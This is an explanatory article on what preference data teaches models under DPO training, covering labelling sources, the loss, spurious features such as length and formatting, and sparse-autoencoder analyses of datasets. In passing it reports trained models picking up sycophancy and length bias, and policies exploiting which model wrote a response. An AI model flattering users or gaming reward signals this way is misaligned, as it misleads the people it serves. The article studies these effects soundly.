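# What preference data in DPO training rewards: length, agreeable openers, refusals and definite answers

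## Preference pairs and how DPO learns from them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones, relative to the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues published the method in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that open research groups were then struggling to reproduce the preference training of commercial models, and that they didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until the autumn. DPO has since become a routine stage in training open models.

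People who build preference datasets want the labels to reflect quality, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. But two responses to the same prompt usually differ in other ways too. One may be longer, open with "you're right", refuse the request, or sound more certain. If such a feature is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, a model trained on the pairs can learn it, whether or not anyone intended it.

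### One pair, and the models around it

Suppose a prompt asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter. One response reads: "No. Bacteria in cooked rice can make a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Refrigerate it within an hour or two, and throw away a pot that stood out all night." The other reads: "Great question! It may be fine if your kitchen is cool." An annotator, probably thinking of food poisoning, picks the first, so it becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. But the chosen response is also about three times as long, skips the compliment, and gives a definite answer where the other hedges. The label is a single bit that covers the safety advice and all of these other differences together.

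DPO usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer keeps two copies of this SFT model. Training changes one copy, called the policy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A reward model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a numerical score. Developers normally train it using the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another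 depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance.

DPO replaces the last two steps with one, which removes the need to train a separate reward model. Researchers still often use reward models alongside DPO to check labels and filter data. However, neither a finding about a reward model nor a count of what a dataset's labels favour is enough to establish how a DPO-trained model behaves.

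### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of preference pairs is human votes. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") contains comparisons made by annotators working on a task that Anthropic set. They compared responses sampled from a language model at high temperature, which makes the output more random. In Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), by contrast, members of the public enter their own prompts, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one by whatever standard they choose.

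Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start a conversation with a model that touches on values, but the two teams generated the responses differently. According to *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the PRISM team sampled independently from 21 language models at high temperature, whereas the Community Alignment team prompted one model to write four candidates with "diverse values". As a result, PRISM responses differ in style and tone, and in whether the model engages with a question about abortion or religion at all. Community Alignment responses are fairly constant in style but vary in content, for instance between concrete steps and advice about one's frame of mind. The generation method therefore limited which preferences the votes could reveal. Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why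 they preferred a response, which is rare in preference data.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many builders instead use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores the responses. UltraFeedback, the best-known dataset built this way, has more than 60,000 prompts from public collections, with responses from 17 models and GPT-4 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which made the choice of winner arbitrary.

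The Tulu 3 mixture is larger, at 272,898 pairs. The Allen Institute for AI combined more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Some responses come from the model in training and others from various open and commercial models, and an LLM judge again did most of the ranking. The mixture has no notes on individual pairs, so users cannot easily tell why a given response won. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work in which LLM judges were biased by length, formatting, and how closely a response resembled the judge's own output.

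A builder can create preference pairs without a judge by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The models' general ranking then replaces a verdict on each pair. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either is. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tulu 3 model, which was trained on the full preference mixture. When they took the chosen responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose by 5.5 points, even though that Llama model is worse at those problems than the model they were training.

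Dolci, the collection of post-training data for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, uses this recipe. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the developers built Dolci Think DPO, the preference set for the reasoning models. Further fine-tuning on the outputs of Qwen3 32B had made their SFT model worse, a sign that it had little left to gain from imitation. The same kind of output became useful again when the developers paired it, as the chosen response, with a deliberately poor one. The set has more than 160,000 prompts, including about 40,700 from WildChat and large shares of science questions and precise instructions. Over this stage, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The developers also worked with LLM-judged pairs and, according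 to Curci and colleagues' summary, found the two kinds of label complementary.

Labelling by model strength has a weakness that a little algebra exposes. Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as the use of bold type. Let $p_c$ be the share of the stronger model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share for the weaker model. If the same two models write every pair, someone who looks at this feature alone can guess the label with accuracy

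$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If bold type appears in 80% of the stronger model's responses and 30% of the weaker model's, the guesser is right 75% of the time without considering the content. More data of the same kind does not help, because the new pairs have the same imbalance. In a pool of many models, a model that often uses bold type sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the imbalance tends to average out. The imbalance remains if better models generally share the habit. For example, stronger models may write longer answers.

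Curci and colleagues tested this by regenerating the responses in a preference dataset that had originally drawn on many models and an LLM judge. The original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The versions written by a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. When they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained did better than with single pairs, but all four scored well below models trained on the judged data. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team, who both got gains from pairs ordered by model strength. Different prompts and generators may account for some of the gap, and Curci and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters. They also did not remove the stylistic differences and train again, which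 would have been the direct test. The algebra holds regardless, but the damage it does in a given dataset depends on how much the two generators differ.

### How often an independent reward model matches the labels

Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model, FsfairX, over five open DPO datasets and checked whether it scored the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. The datasets were the Tulu 3 mixture; UltraFeedback; ORPO, a compilation of 44,218 pairs; HelpSteer2, which has human ratings for 10,681 prompts; and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected response is working code with bugs inserted on purpose. This comparison is the closest substitute for re-judging the datasets by hand, which nobody has done.

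In the first four datasets it did so for only 70–80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The rate was higher for the code pairs, as expected when the flaw is a planted bug. A second reward model gave broadly similar results. In HelpSteer2 the score differences also cluster around zero, so many of its pairs compare two nearly equal responses.

The 20–30% mismatch is best read as a measure of how contestable the labels are, not as the share that are wrong, because the reward model, FsfairX, also learned from preference data and can make mistakes. Agreement is ambiguous too, since if the labels and the reward model both favour longer answers, they will match on many pairs because of length rather than quality.

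Some evidence suggests that the contested pairs do harm. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset outside the main comparison, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pairs whose order the reward model confirmed. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 points for a Llama model and 0.37 for a Qwen model. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered the averages by 1.08 and 0.67 points, though that rule also discards 60% of the data. All these differences are small. The same team then built a mixture from all five original datasets, filtering on prompt quality and task type as well as confirmed order. It is 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 mixture, and the Llama model averaged 56.0 after training on it, compared with 54.0 with Tulu 3 and 50.1 before any DPO. Because the mixture used several filters, the gain can't be attributed to label checking alone.

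### The loss

DPO turns each pair into a single number, the loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.
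- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, which gives length a role of its own.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the log-ratio. It is zero if training has left the probability of the response unchanged, positive if the response has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely.
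- $\beta$ is a positive number, fixed in advance, that scales the log-ratios. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small one lets it move further.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about a twentieth. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into 0.62, which is the probability the policy implicitly assigns to the observed label, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

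The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, shows what happens next. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\, w\,(g_c - g_r)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected response, and the weight $w$ equals $\sigma$ of minus the margin. A training step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and $w$ sets how hard. In the example $w$ is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 0.38. The table gives the same quantities for other cases, all with $\beta = 0.1$.

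| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pair in the wrong order | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Pair well separated | +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels, and almost none to pairs it already ranks as labelled by a wide margin. This is sensible when the labels are right, but a pair with a mistaken or arbitrary label keeps training the model toward that label for as long as the model ranks the pair sensibly.

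The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the row in which both responses have become less likely has the same loss as the worked example. Lambert warns that the policy can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of the rejected response faster than that of the chosen one, and that in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model the probability of the chosen responses could drift down while the margin widened. The lost probability shifts to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data.

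### The optimum, and what the label leaves out

The loss looks arbitrary on first sight, but it follows from the RLHF objective. That objective asks for a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward $r(x,y)$ on average, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best possible policy has a closed form:

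$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy is the reference distribution with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. The term $Z(x)$ only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only about 1.5.

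Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss. The log-ratio times $\beta$ therefore acts as a reward, and researchers call it the policy's implicit reward.

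The preference data record which response won but not why, so the update applies to the winning response as a whole. In the rice example, one training step makes the warning about toxins more likely, along with the response's length, its bare "No" and its lack of a compliment. Only what the two responses share drops out. If both opened with the same words, the gradients for those words would be identical and would cancel. DPO therefore learns from all the differences within a pair at once, and the model can only learn which ones matter from the other pairs in the dataset. A feature that appears more often in winning responses than in losing ones gets a net push upward, while one that appears equally often in both is pushed both ways.

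Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the optimum without assuming that the labels follow Bradley–Terry at all. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest possible loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

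The only measure of quality here is how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The exponent can also magnify small imbalances. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 10% more common among the chosen than among the rejected has its probability multiplied by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, before rescaling. This describes an ideal policy with unlimited data and training. Real runs stop well short of it, and how close they get has to be measured.

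In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) decompose the closed form in another way, by treating the reward as a set of concept scores, such as helpfulness and honesty. They show that if the concepts are statistically independent, each adds its own term to the log-probability of a response. Some of these concepts may merely correlate with the labels, but the optimum includes their terms just as it includes the intended ones. The independence assumption is strong, since helpful answers tend to be longer and better organised. When concepts are correlated like this, we cannot tell from the data alone how much credit each should get.

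The training curves in the study by Curci and colleagues fit this account. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Reward accuracy was about 27% higher on data written by a single pair of models than on the judged data from many models, but the benchmark results were worse. The policies had become very good at telling chosen from rejected responses, apparently in large part by learning which of the two models had written each one.

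## What it means for a dataset to reward a feature

The policies in Curci and colleagues' experiment apparently learned a habit that nobody set out to teach. This can happen only if the responses within a pair differ in the habit and the habit is more common among either the preferred responses or the rejected ones.

Movva and colleagues give each condition a name. They begin by splitting the process that produces a preference dataset into three parts:

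$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Someone writes a prompt $p$, one or more models write the responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a rater supplies the label $y$, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. A measurable preference is a feature on which the two responses differ, so it depends only on the prompts and responses. For example, if both responses to every prompt took a secular view of moral questions, we couldn't learn from the labels whether raters prefer a traditional view. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts the label, so it also depends on the raters. Dataset builders can check the measurable preferences before collecting any labels, and generate different responses if a feature they care about never varies.

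Many measurable differences between responses don't clearly predict the labels. In LMArena, Movva and colleagues found 22 features they could describe reliably, but only 7 predicted the votes. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 did. This is partly because Community Alignment is the largest dataset they studied, and a statistical test on more pairs detects smaller effects. At least four of those 29 features change the win rate by 3 percentage points or less. It is therefore more useful to know how strongly the labels favour a feature than whether they favour it at all.

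### Artefacts, legitimate preferences and noise

An artefact is an expressed preference that the dataset's builders did not mean to reward for its own sake. Since this definition depends on what the builders wanted, counting features in the pairs can identify candidates but can't show which are artefacts.

Length is the standard example. The longer answer about leftover rice deserved to win because the extra words included the warning about toxins. A rater who picks it legitimately prefers a complete answer, but the choice also favours the longer one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that answers which are both complete and succinct are rare, so a dataset will contain few pairs that could separate completeness from length. Length becomes an artefact if the dataset's builders wanted completeness but the labels also reward padding.

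In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace several faults of trained models, including length bias and sycophancy, to correlations of this kind. They train reward models for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score should stay the same when an irrelevant property of the response changes and everything else stays fixed. To test for length bias, one could pad the rice answer with repetition and see whether its score rises. But someone still has to decide which properties are irrelevant, and that can depend on the prompt. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that conciseness matters more in a summary than in creative writing.

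A reward model can confuse two legitimate qualities when they are correlated in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, which includes GPT-4 scores for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on the texts and this rater's choices, without the scores. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation, but on only 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was negative. A gap of 4.8 points appeared even when the training correlation was zero, so the correlation accounts for only about 3 of the 8 points. At a training correlation of 0.9, the gap grew to almost 10 points. The actual correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so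 the 0.6 case is the realistic one, at least for reward models. The experiment did not include a DPO-trained policy.

Label noise is a different problem from artefacts. A label is noisy if it could as easily have gone the other way, because the rater slipped, read in a hurry or faced a tie, as with the equal GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback. If a feature would win 70% of its pairs but one label in five flips at random, it wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Random noise pulls a preference toward 50% but doesn't reverse it, so its direction can still be detected with enough pairs. An artefact consistently favours certain responses, so a larger dataset only makes it easier to learn.

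The two are harder to tell apart when raters have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, that people often give answers without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the context. They think this is especially common for judgments about values. If the cue is a confident tone or a tidy layout, the choice in any one pair may look arbitrary, but thousands of such choices may still produce an artefact.

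### A feature need not have caused the choice

Movva and colleagues caution that the features they find correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choices. This is consistent with the DPO loss, which does not include the rater's reasons.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators may have been rejecting advice nobody had asked for, rather than sustainability itself. In one, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly. In another, a user wants to build a first website, and the losing response starts with the environmental impact of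 web hosting. Politics probably plays some part too, since Movva and colleagues also found that the strength of the effect varies with annotators' political views and country. Whatever the reason, a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

Correlations between features cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a feature appears in only one response in each of 1,000 pairs, and that response wins 620 times. This looks like a solid preference for the feature. Suppose we then split the pairs by length, and that in the rest of the dataset the longer response wins 70% of the time.

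| The response with the feature is | Pairs | Wins | Win rate | Wins expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer than its rival | 800 | 560 | 70% | 560 |
| shorter than its rival | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60 |
| all pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% | 620 |

Length accounts for all 620 wins, and the feature adds nothing. The feature seemed to be preferred only because it tends to appear in longer responses. If it had won 600 of the 800 pairs and 80 of the 200, it would have beaten the expected figure in both rows, and some preference for it would have remained after adjusting for length.

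DPO makes no such adjustment in advance. At the start of training every pair counts equally, so with 620 wins against 380 losses, training favors the feature. In a simplified model with one adjustable weight for the feature and another for length, both weights rise at first. The feature's weight then falls back to zero as length comes to account for the labels. If training stopped early, the feature would keep some weight it should not have. The fall to zero also depends on the 200 pairs in which the response with the feature is shorter. If the response with the feature were longer in all 1,000 pairs, any split of the credit between length and the feature would fit the labels equally well.

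*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes these problems in statistical terms, treating the response pair as a treatment, the label as its outcome and the prompt as a possible confounder, meaning something that influences both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also consider the rater. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. A dataset in which users rate replies to their own questions would then show a preference for jargon that holds mainly among experts. Comparing responses of equal length would not fix this, because the difference is in who asked the question. Researchers can remove such confounding more directly by rewriting a response so that only one feature changes, but most analyses of existing datasets have to rely on statistical adjustment.

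### Finding features without a list

A researcher who suspects that a dataset rewards a particular feature can test for it, as Sharma and colleagues did with a regression on a fixed list of features that included agreement with the user. This approach misses any feature left off the list, and few people would have thought to include sustainability. *What's In My Human Feedback?* instead derives its features from the responses.

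Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Tulu 3 mixture, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) and a set of Reddit comments, where upvotes determine which of two replies to a post counts as preferred. They first removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate the labels on such questions and the numerical representations the method uses are unlikely to capture it. The findings therefore cover only open-ended conversation, which is just part of a mixture like Tulu 3.

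Next, a separate model converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a new list, $e_\Delta$, that represents how the two responses differ. This list contains useful information, but its individual numbers have no meaning a person could name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these numbers in a more readable form. It is a small neural network in two parts. The encoder turns its input into a set of features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. With constant terms left out,

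$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of adjustable numbers and training makes the rebuilt $\hat{e}_\Delta$ as close to $e_\Delta$ as possible. TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the others to zero. This is the sparse part. Because the decoder has only a handful of features to work with for any pair, each feature tends to settle on one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis.

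SAEs need tens of thousands of features to capture the internal workings of a language model, but far fewer to describe the differences between two responses. Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, of which about 4 are active in an average pair. The limit on active features applies across a whole batch of pairs, so a pair with many differences can have more than 4 and a nearly identical pair can have fewer. A feature's value is positive when response A shows more of it and negative when response B does.

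The choice of 32 features is partly a matter of taste. With 128 features, the SAE for Community Alignment found 72 distinct differences, up from 24 with 32 features. But across the seven datasets, the extra features did not improve predictions of the labels.

At this stage a feature is only a number, with no description. To describe it, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is very active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different examples until they have five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if the correlation could plausibly be due to chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass this test. When the researchers replaced the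 SAE with principal component analysis, an older way of condensing data that doesn't force most values to zero, only 4.9 passed.

The labels come in only at the last step, a logistic regression that estimates how each feature $z_j$ relates to winning:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the two responses, and $\gamma$ accounts for the effect of length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures the effect that remains for the feature, which would be zero in the example of the 1,000 pairs. The constant $\alpha$ captures any tendency to choose response A regardless of content, which should be small because the researchers shuffled the order.

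For easier reading, they convert the result into a win-rate change, which is the percentage of the time a response wins when only it has the feature, minus the percentage when only its rival does. A change of +20 points means the response with the feature wins about 60% of such pairs, because 60 minus 40 is 20. Reading it as a 70% win rate, which would be a change of +40 points, overstates the effect twofold.

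The regression adjusts only for length. If bold type and bullet points usually appear together, their separate regressions count much of the same effect, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Adjusting for length can also hide part of a legitimate preference for completeness when responses are longer because they are more complete.

### How well the features explain the labels

Movva and colleagues measured how much the features miss by comparing the SAE's predictions with those of a reward model that they trained on the same data and treated as the best achievable. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The last column below gives the features' improvement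 over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | Features with a reliable description | Features that predict the label | AUC, SAE features | AUC, reward model | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
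| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. But in HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets, the features miss most of what the labels reward. The SAE is only part of the reason, since a predictor that used the full embeddings of the responses reached just 0.647. Adding information about how the response relates to the prompt raised that to 0.674. One likely reason the features miss so much is that whether a reply is right can depend on the HH-RLHF prompt, and the SAE takes only the responses as input. Findings about single features in HH-RLHF may well be correct, but they describe a small part of what a model could learn from it.

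A high share doesn't make the features legitimate, since the reward model learns any artefacts from the same labels.

The written explanations in Community Alignment provide a different kind of check, since the SAE never sees them. For 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge compared the annotator's stated reason with the features active in that pair. It found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator liked a bike route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the SAE had flagged the list. But the judge had instructions to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for something would match a feature that described its absence. The result therefore supports the claim that the SAE finds things annotators notice, but it is weaker evidence about whether they like or dislike them. People also report their own reasons unreliably,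 as the researchers acknowledge.

Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for working out what raters prefer. The features also changed little when Movva and colleagues used another embedding model or retrained with a different random seed, though they ran both checks only on HH-RLHF.

Readable features seem to have less predictive power. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used the same kind of SAE to study the choices of three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). The SAE's 32 features, 18 of them readable, predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features drawn from a network trained to predict those choices raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 had a description that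 held up. Evidently, much of what drives an LLM judge's labels can be predicted but is hard to put into words.

### When datasets pull in opposite directions

Each SAE learns its own features, so results from different datasets can't be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 features general enough to occur in several datasets. They had GPT-5-mini mark which response in a pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then ran the same regression, again controlling for length.

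Raters generally favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across datasets, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM annotators disliked most of the 12 features. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance that stresses harms and drawbacks, whereas Community Alignment annotators penalised it. Broadly, preferences on Reddit and LMArena contrasted with those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A claim that "human feedback" rewards jokes or criticism is therefore incomplete without the name of the dataset.

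These comparisons can't show that the raters have different tastes, because the prompts and responses differ too. A joke may suit a Reddit thread but be out of place in a conversation about abortion. Wedgwood and colleagues avoid this problem by having LLM judges label pairs that people had already labelled, so any disagreement must come from the labels. On a combination of Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, the judges and the human raters agreed about 70% of the time. On Reddit threads about academic life and legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with the voters on only about 30% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the model and the voters must have favoured opposite things fairly consistently. For example, legal-advice voters liked replies that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Replacing human votes with an LLM judge can therefore reverse an expressed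 preference even when the responses stay the same.

Conflicts like these matter because developers routinely train on mixtures of datasets. Suppose jokes win 65% of the relevant pairs in one dataset and 40% in another that has three times as many such pairs. In the combined data, jokes win about 46%. Someone who examined only the mixture would conclude that its labels were nearly neutral about jokes, even though one dataset favors them and the other disfavors them. A model that couldn't distinguish the two datasets' prompts would learn roughly the average preference.

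When a dataset judges two kinds of prompts by different standards, a model that can tell the prompts apart might learn both standards and switch between them. An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggests this. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for both standards on every pair, and trained three types of reward model that took the standard to apply as an input. When each standard always appeared with its own kind of prompt in training, all three types scored below 55% on pairs that combined a standard with the other kind of prompt, apparently because the models had tied the standard to the prompts. Accuracy on these pairs rose as the training data included more of them.

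It is still unclear which of these outcomes DPO produces. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, but they did not train on a mixture to test this. The filtered mixture that Djuhera and colleagues assembled from five datasets outscored the Tulu 3 mixture, so mixing is compatible with good benchmark results. However, their tests covered general ability and coding, and would reveal little about whether a model had learned contradictory lessons about tone. To find out what a mixture rewards, a developer has to measure each feature in every component, then check whether the prompts are distinct enough for a model to tell the components apart.

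## Length and formatting

Length is the easiest feature of a response to measure and one of the best documented. The complaint that preference training makes models wordy combines three claims: that chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average, that raters favour the longer of two equally good responses, and that DPO produces answers longer than the data would lead us to expect. A word count is enough to test the first claim, but the second requires pairs of equal quality and the third requires a trained model. The results can differ. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet a model trained on it with DPO wrote answers about twice as long.

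### How much longer the chosen responses are

The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 30%, depending on the dataset. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured it in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a set of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in UltraFeedback, about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and RLHFlow-Preference, a compilation of 700,000 pairs from open datasets. The Tulu 3 figures come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where Geng and colleagues compared them with their own data.

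| Dataset | Unit | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mixture | tokens | 443.9 | 441.3 | 0.6% |
| HH-RLHF | tokens | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5% |
| TL;DR | tokens | 37.9 | 35.2 | 8% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | words | 167.3 | 140.0 | 19% |
| Chatbot Arena | words | 191.6 | 159.8 | 20% |
| UltraFeedback | words | 202.6 | 155.5 | 30% |

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives a smaller relative gap for HH-RLHF, with means of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of less than 2%. Sixteen characters is about three words, or four tokens, which is the gap Park and colleagues found, so the two measurements probably agree. The percentage is probably smaller because each HH-RLHF record contains the whole conversation as well as the final reply, and the 2026 averages seem to include that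 shared part. The difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation of response lengths, which is about 74 tokens.

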